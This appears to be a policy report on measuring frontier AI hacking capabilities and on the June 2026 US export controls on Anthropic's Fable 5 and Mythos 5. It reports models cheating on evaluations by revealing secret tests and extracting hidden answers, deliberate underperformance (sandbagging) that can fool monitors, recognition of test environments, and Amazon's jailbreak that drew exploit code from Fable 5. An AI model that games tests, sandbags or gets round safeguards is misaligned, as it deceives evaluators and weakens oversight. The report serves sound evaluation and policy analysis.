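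Three successes, if legitimate, are enough to prove that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, undefended network without human help once it has access. There were too few attempts to conclude that the later checkpoint was better than the earlier one, or that GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint were equally good. If the two checkpoints' true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, UK AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which could take more than four billion tokens per checkpoint.

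The same tests produced other useful evidence. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. This average is more informative than a count of complete successes because it includes progress made in incomplete attempts. The later checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of 10 attempts. The later checkpoint probably was better than the earlier one, but the increase from three to six complete successes is weak evidence of that.

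Even the low end of an interval may be worrying, because an attacker can try again. At a true success rate of 6.7 per cent, a model with 10 independent attempts has about an even chance of finishing at least once. At 30 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. But these figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, as in the simulation. In a real company, the first failure might alert the security team.

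Two simulations are also a narrow basis for a general claim about hacking. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this problem with an automated system that builds simulated networks out of smaller exercises. The system produced 1,148 test networks with 287 different chains of attack. Leading AI agents were much better at the initial break-in than at moving from one machine to the next. A model's result on a single fixed network may therefore depend quite heavily on how that network is laid out.

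Officials also need to check which version of a model the testers used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early results came from an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version, so the claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good was true only of the checkpoint.

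### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Tests can understate capability, but they can also overstate it if a model scores well without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

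METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways, using the same attempts each time:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually marks a model that steals the answer as having failed, because it hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case this rule understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either that the model could do the work or that it couldn't, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time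 work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The choice of scoring rule also changes where the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. An official who saw only one of the figures could make a defensible decision without knowing that another scoring rule supported the opposite one. The cheating is also relevant to anyone worried about hacking, since exploiting a bug to get at hidden files is a minor hack.

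METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

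UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined, not just OpenAI's, tried to cheat on cyber tests at least some of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates from 7.8 per cent of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. UK AISI regards such rates as minimum estimates because its automated monitor can miss cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI has people read the records of the attempts behind its published results, and it says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Officials can reasonably give more weight to scores that people have checked in this way.

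### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test network may look artificial, or a task may resemble published benchmarks. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently than it would in use. In particular, it might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

According to the *Trends Report*, UK AISI and others have found that a model told to underperform can do badly on dangerous tasks and normally on harmless ones, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. There is much less evidence that models do this on their own initiative. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that wrote out an intention to underperform, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that left such an intention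 out of its written reasoning.

It has become harder to keep models from recognizing tests. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name and reconstructed part of the history of its research. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Testers therefore can't assume that a model takes a test for real work, though neither finding shows that a model hid an ability.

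Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from a model's written output and from its internal activity. In UK AISI's experiments, reading the internal activity worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because an honest mistake on a hard problem looks much like a deliberate one. Further training on similar tasks can sometimes bring out an ability that a model doesn't show when asked, but UK AISI often lacks the access needed to do this training.

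The possibility of sandbagging makes a low score weaker evidence for an export decision, but it doesn't undermine a high score. Officials also have to consider that a company could in principle train its model to imitate a weaker one in order to stay below a licensing threshold. UK AISI found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained this way than in models told to underperform.

### From capability to harm

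Even an accurate score only describes what a model did in a test, whereas export officials are trying to prevent harm outside it. For Mythos Preview to cause a serious breach, someone with bad intentions needs access to the model and a way into a network. The attack then has to get past the network's defences before anyone notices and stops it. "The Last Ones" covers the middle of this sequence, under conditions that favour the attacker. UK AISI says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system.

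Testing models against people actively defending a network would provide some of the missing information. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are now necessary because simpler ones are no longer hard enough for AI agents. But they cost much more to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that beats a mediocre team might lose to an excellent one, so the official would also need to know which team resembles the likely victims.

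Trials with people provide another kind of evidence. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, giving some a frontier model and others only the internet. The group with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would imply about 54 per cent for the group with the model. A trial of this kind measures marginal uplift fairly directly, at least over internet searches, but producing a pathogen takes more than a feasible written protocol.

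Records of what happens after release come closest to measuring harm, but they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted serious software vulnerabilities disclosed at 21 organisations. The number in May 2026, after Anthropic had given some companies Mythos Preview to check their software, was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. The rise could reflect a much better model, more spending, or both. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

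These were defenders looking for flaws to fix. To estimate the risk of attacks, officials would need to know whether hostile groups have access to the model, whether they have used it, and whether it did anything for them that their existing tools could not. Intelligence agencies and developers' logs can provide some of this evidence, and a better benchmark can't replace it. Officials who can't wait for it have to act on test results and their own judgement about the rest.

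### Ranking models with imperfect tests

Defenders of capability tests can accept all this and reply that officials often need to know only which of two models is more capable. If testers give both models the same tasks, tools and budget, many of the errors affect both, and the ranking may be right even when both scores are too low. MIRI's analysis supports this to some extent, since models trained with more computing power scored higher at every token budget.

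Combining several tests makes a ranking more reliable. Epoch AI merged about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, most of which measure how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap a little, but the index is much better evidence than the 10 attempts each model had at "The Last Ones" that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. The gap was clear only on newer, harder benchmarks, because both models were close to full marks on several of the old ones.

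The ranking of models can still change with the test conditions. UK AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a low limit understates the gap between them. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar to the closed Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but similar only to the older Opus 4.5 on another type of test.

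A ranking is most useful for checking whether the government treats similar models alike. An official can't use it to decide whether either model is dangerous enough to control, because that requires an absolute judgement. An imprecise score can be good enough for that too, if the whole interval is well above or below the danger level. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low risk for automating AI research or for copying itself and operating out of control, because even a horizon of 350 minutes didn't concern it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under METR's usual rule ran from five hours to 40, so a licensing threshold of, say, 20 hours would have fallen in the middle of it.

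## What happened when the United States controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday the US government heard that Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Officials took about a day to decide what the finding meant, and by Friday night Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline everywhere. The government has not published its evidence, so this account relies mostly on Anthropic's statements and on unnamed officials and company sources, who contradict each other on several points.

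### Distrust before the release

Anthropic and the administration already had two disputes. The first was over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No American business had received that label before, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

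The second dispute was over Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations a Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations that would get access, many of them abroad, and the government approved it. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the company later told officials that it had added about 50 others. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China Found on Anthropic's* repeats the Post's claim that Anthropic did not name the added organisations for several days.

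One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the access without any such threat.

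The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was on sale. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. But the claim is unconfirmed, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's sources were anonymous and that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper.

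### Amazon's report reaches the government

On 9 June the government and Anthropic both knew that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect. Government testers had helped attack them before the launch, and Anthropic said publicly at the time that people would probably find some jailbreaks. But neither had an example of a jailbreak from the model on sale.

Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within two days. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, so Anthropic probably knew about the technique before the government did.

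Accounts differ on how officials found out about the problem. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June, during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests themselves.

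Amazon's motives are unclear in either version. It competes with Anthropic, resells its models, and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. That would have been a reason to look at the whole market, but the government acted against one company.

At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody has said publicly which companies they were or whether they had found anything themselves. Their calls would be much stronger evidence if each company had made its own discovery than if they were all calling about Amazon's.

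A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The findings proved that someone could get round the safeguards, which Anthropic had never denied. Whether they also proved that the result was dangerous depends on the NSA's assessment of the vulnerabilities, which is secret.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was necessary.

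Kessler did not give a date for the evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it realised it had to deal with the issue, but did not say when. Officials had less than 24 hours between Thursday evening and the letter, which is enough time to repeat one technique but hardly enough to find out how many other models would respond the same way. They could have used pre-launch tests to judge the model's general abilities, but those tests had not stopped the release.

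### Friday 12 June

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met that morning to discuss the model. Officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked to speak to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls with various officials, Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that left most of the safeguards working, but Bessent and Cairncross disagreed.

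An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Some later accounts, such as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, link the 90-minute deadline to the Commerce letter instead. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline in the source's account.

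The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. American users did not need one. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government may have wanted the models offline for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which relies on an unnamed US official, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans as well, and nationality checks would not have solved Anthropic's problem.

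### Several explanations for one order

The letter named a risk but, as Bloomberg reported, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This closely follows the regulation's wording, so it shows which legal test Commerce claimed to have met, but not which intelligence service Commerce had in mind or how that service would get the models.

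Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so by Friday night it probably understood Amazon's finding at least as well as the government did. But it did not know why the government considered the finding so serious, or whether intelligence had played a part.

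Officials gave reporters further reasons that were not in the letter. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another blamed Anthropic's behaviour (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) includes that post and the only direct report that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

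| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials object to the release? | They tried to get the company to pause it, an official told Axios | They knew the date and raised no objection, a source told Axios; they approved the release, a source told Reuters |
| What did the bypass expose? | Parts of the model that threaten national security, sources told Axios | Minor flaws that other models also find |
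| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, according to Sacks | No, a source told Axios |
| Had a China-linked group gained access? | Officials suspected it, a source told Albergotti | Officials never raised it with the company |

The disagreement about the release may be smaller than it looks. The official who mentioned a request to pause gave no date for it, and the next day Axios reported that officials had spent hours on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn. He may well have meant that effort, which came when Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. "Approval" is also an odd word for what Anthropic received, since no agency had a formal procedure for approving models and the framework under the June executive order did not exist yet. Perhaps officials tested the model, heard the release date and said nothing, and Anthropic took that as permission.

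The two sides also agree on more of what happened in Friday's calls than Sacks's post suggests. Amodei argued that the problem was not serious, and Anthropic did not withdraw the model that afternoon. Sacks called this a refusal, while the source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. A recording of the calls might not show which description is fairer.

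The report about China deserves the most caution. Albergotti had one source and wrote that it was unclear which organisation had used Mythos, how it had gained access and how the White House had found out. Nolan, summarising the report, wrote that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but the version of Albergotti's article updated on 13 June does not make that connection. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the outlet's earlier reporting as being about partners with links to China, apparently meaning the South Korean company. The "China-linked group" may therefore have been an approved partner that Anthropic had already cut off, in which case the report provides no evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

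No public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute caused the order. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection, and the calls from Amazon and others are enough to explain the timing. But the dispute had left officials less willing to accept Amodei's assurances, and one told Axios that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed.

### Talks and two more letters

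Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that Thursday. Besides asking about Commerce's tests, they wanted to know when the government had first told Anthropic of its concerns, and whether the company had seen the facts behind those concerns and had a chance to fix the problem. They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified setting.

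Meanwhile, the two sides had started to exchange the information each lacked. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The US official who spoke to Axios in July said the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it the changes were not good enough. It made more changes, and agency heads then approved them one after another.

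On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Anthropic no longer had to check the nationality of users at the named organisations, which was much harder than checking which organisation they belonged to.

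According to Axios, the letter said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place, so for four days selected users could use Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, while nobody outside the company could use Fable 5, the version with stronger ones. This makes sense if the officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model, but less sense if they were worried about jailbreaks, since Mythos 5's users have little need to jailbreak it.

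The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter mentions three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the same three, based on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

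The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers object that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. A commitment to "address security risks" is broad enough that Anthropic could believe it was complying while an official believed it was not.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations, so some earlier users still lacked access. Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Since the licence requirement had gone, the restriction on Mythos 5 apparently depended on Anthropic's cooperation rather than on export law. On 3 July, Axios still could not say when users in allied countries would get Mythos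 5.

### Anthropic repeats Amazon's test

On 30 June Anthropic published its own investigation of Amazon's report. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five of Anthropic's own models, one of which was the small Haiku 4.5.

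These results come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the outcome. Its announcement says that the weaker models "could" do the tasks, but not how often they succeeded. That wording covers both a model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts and one that finds it every time, though the second is much more useful to an attacker. Still, Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have repeated the comparison, so Anthropic would have risked being quickly corrected if it had made up the results.

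The company's first account, on 12 June, described Amazon's findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. By 30 June the company acknowledged that the model had written exploit code. Public reports had meanwhile made the bypass sound considerably worse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises them as saying that the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including the discovery of previously unknown flaws. Anyone with Amazon's report could check whether the flaws were new by looking them up in public databases.

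Anthropic explained the incident by how it sets its filters. The filters block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, in case they miss something worse. Anthropic made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. In its view, Amazon's technique unlocked routine defensive work within this margin, but not the abilities that set Mythos apart. The explanation is plausible, though Anthropic itself decides which requests belong in the margin.

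Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It didn't publish the number of attempts behind that figure. A tester would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 99 per cent, and more if any got through. The figure also covers only "the specific technique", so it doesn't show how well the filter blocks variations. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts would also be more likely to be caught by Anthropic's monitoring, and the company says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

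Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's retest, that model found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. If the retest is right, the new filter did little to keep that information from an attacker. It also flags ordinary customers' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official gave a less flattering account, saying that CAISI had rejected the first set of changes. CAISI could have held both views, since very strong safeguards may still have a gap that testers want closed.

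In the same announcement Anthropic made four commitments, which are more specific than those in Lutnick's letter:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
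- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing for it.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The second would do most to prevent a repeat of June. If Anthropic had sent officials Amazon's finding along with the results from weaker models, they would have had the comparison before Jassy called. But the company promises to report "significant" jailbreaks, and it considered this one minor. Under its own commitment it might not have reported it at all. (It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon and others, which could help if officials accept it.)

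### Security experts and allied countries

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She is the most useful outside source because she saw the evidence, though Anthropic chose her.

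An open letter on 14 June asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported more than 50 signatures, and a later report put the number above 80. The signatories, who included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, argued that rival models could do similar work and that the restrictions would slow down people who fix software flaws. One of them, Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs but only an incremental advance. Another, Alex Stamos, called the order an overreaction, a view based partly on conversations with people involved. The signatories' expertise makes them good judges of what other models can do. But there is no sign that most of them had seen Amazon's report or any classified material, so they could not rule out a reason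 the government had not disclosed.

Even some people who favour export controls on AI were puzzled by the order's scope. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). He noted that it barred Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research.

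Politicians in allied countries mostly discussed their dependence on the United States. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. South Korean government agencies and companies had only just joined Glasswing (Park, 2026, *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). These complaints did not depend on whether Amazon's bypass was dangerous, because an ally could accept the American assessment in full and still object to losing the model overnight without seeing that assessment.

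At the G7 summit in France the following week, allied leaders called for cooperation on safety standards, and Amodei urged them not to splinter over regulation. Semafor reported that European officials were still frustrated after the partial release of 26 June, which excluded foreign organisations. The order also conflicted with Washington's plan to sell more American AI abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said the government's willingness to cut off foreign users so abruptly showed that its decision makers no longer considered the strategy behind that plan relevant.

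### Disagreements about facts and about risk

The right records would resolve some of these disputes. Anthropic's logs and American intelligence could probably show whether a China-linked group had used Mythos and what it did with the model. Repeating Amazon's prompts on other models would show whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything those models did not. Emails between Anthropic and CAISI from early June might show what officials said about the release. Each side had information on all of these questions that the other lacked, and a few more days of talks before the order could have settled at least the comparison with other models.

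Officials and Anthropic were also making different comparisons. Anthropic compared what the bypass had released with what other models offer, and found no difference. An administration official compared other models with the whole of Mythos, without its safeguards, telling Axios that they were not a threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. Both can be right, and how much the official's comparison matters depends on how likely someone is to turn a narrow bypass into a universal one. Nobody could have tested that in a day. UK AISI had broken every system it had tried by December 2025, which gave officials some reason to worry, even though thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

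The remaining disagreement was about how much risk to accept, which more testing would not have resolved. Both sides agreed that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that people would find jailbreaks. One official cited this as evidence that Anthropic was irresponsible, while Anthropic argued that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. More testing also would not have answered the official who wanted the model offline until the government's own defences were ready, because his argument depended on what Mythos could do and how exposed the government was, not on what Amazon had found.

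Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could find the same flaws, but they imposed the controls anyway. They lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had a new filter and had made promises about its future conduct. Officials' view of the most advanced models had not obviously softened, since CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared such models' capabilities to nuclear weapons that same day. The specialists may have spent the 18 days checking Anthropic's claims and found them correct, or officials may mainly have wanted, and obtained, more say over how the company releases and repairs its models. The published parts of Lutnick's letters are consistent with either explanation.

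## When is a model treated as dangerous, and when as an ordinary product?

From 1 July 2026 anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The two differed in their safeguards and in who was allowed to use them. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also depended on what an attacker could already get from other models. A change in the safeguards, the permitted users or the available alternatives can make a dangerous model an ordinary product, or the reverse, even if its weights stay the same.

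### The same request in two categories

Anthropic's rules for individual requests work similarly. In early July it published a description of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block. The description sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a network to test its security, which professionals do every day. The legitimate and harmful versions of that work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic can't yet check this well enough, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse both. It is meant to allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, and all benign ones, such as debugging.

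Finding software flaws falls into two of the groups, as low-risk if other models or tools can already find the flaw and high-risk if other widely available models can't easily do so. A request that Fable 5 should refuse in July could therefore become acceptable in December if a competitor released a better model in between. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a classifier can't determine for certain whether a customer's code contains a flaw that GPT-5.5 would miss.

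A company can still sell a model that has a high risk level. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers belong to, treats a high risk level as a trigger for additional safeguards, and the developer can sell the model once they are in place.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Two OpenAI releases show how differently the government and developers can treat models with worrying abilities. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first, while the administration built its testing framework. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

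The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to an initial group of about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. If Axios is right, officials were in effect deciding who could be a customer. OpenAI's wording leaves open that they may have received little more than a list. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI therefore had its own equivalents of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but for about two weeks it offered both to the same small group.

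OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. The request cited general security concerns, and no published account mentions a jailbreak or a particular test result behind it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's situation. OpenAI was still unhappy with the arrangement, and Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

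OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra was much more alarming. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. Its earlier models had reached only High, the level below (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By its definition, a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

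OpenAI released Astra anyway, after slowing the launch to add safeguards and restricting access to the model's strongest cyber tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users may have to review actions that the safeguards flag in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding product Codex, while a task run through the API stops if an action is flagged.

No export licence requirement for Astra has become public. Capability alone doesn't seem to explain this, because OpenAI's description of Astra is far more worrying than Amazon's report on Fable 5, which contained a few flaws and a single exploit. Officials may have decided that the restrictions on Astra were sufficient, or they may have tested the model and found OpenAI's safeguards good enough. They were probably also more willing to trust OpenAI because it had raised the alarm itself. CAISI no longer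 publishes its results, so outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI wrote about Astra and don't know what officials saw.

### Uplift compared with what?

To estimate marginal uplift, officials need to compare what an attacker could do with the model and without it. The result depends heavily on which other tools officials assume the attacker has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a certain company using ordinary hacking tools, 10 per cent using the best AI model already on sale and 12 per cent using a new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points over ordinary tools but two over the existing model. Requiring a licence for the new model would reduce the company's risk by only those two points, because the gang would use the existing model instead.

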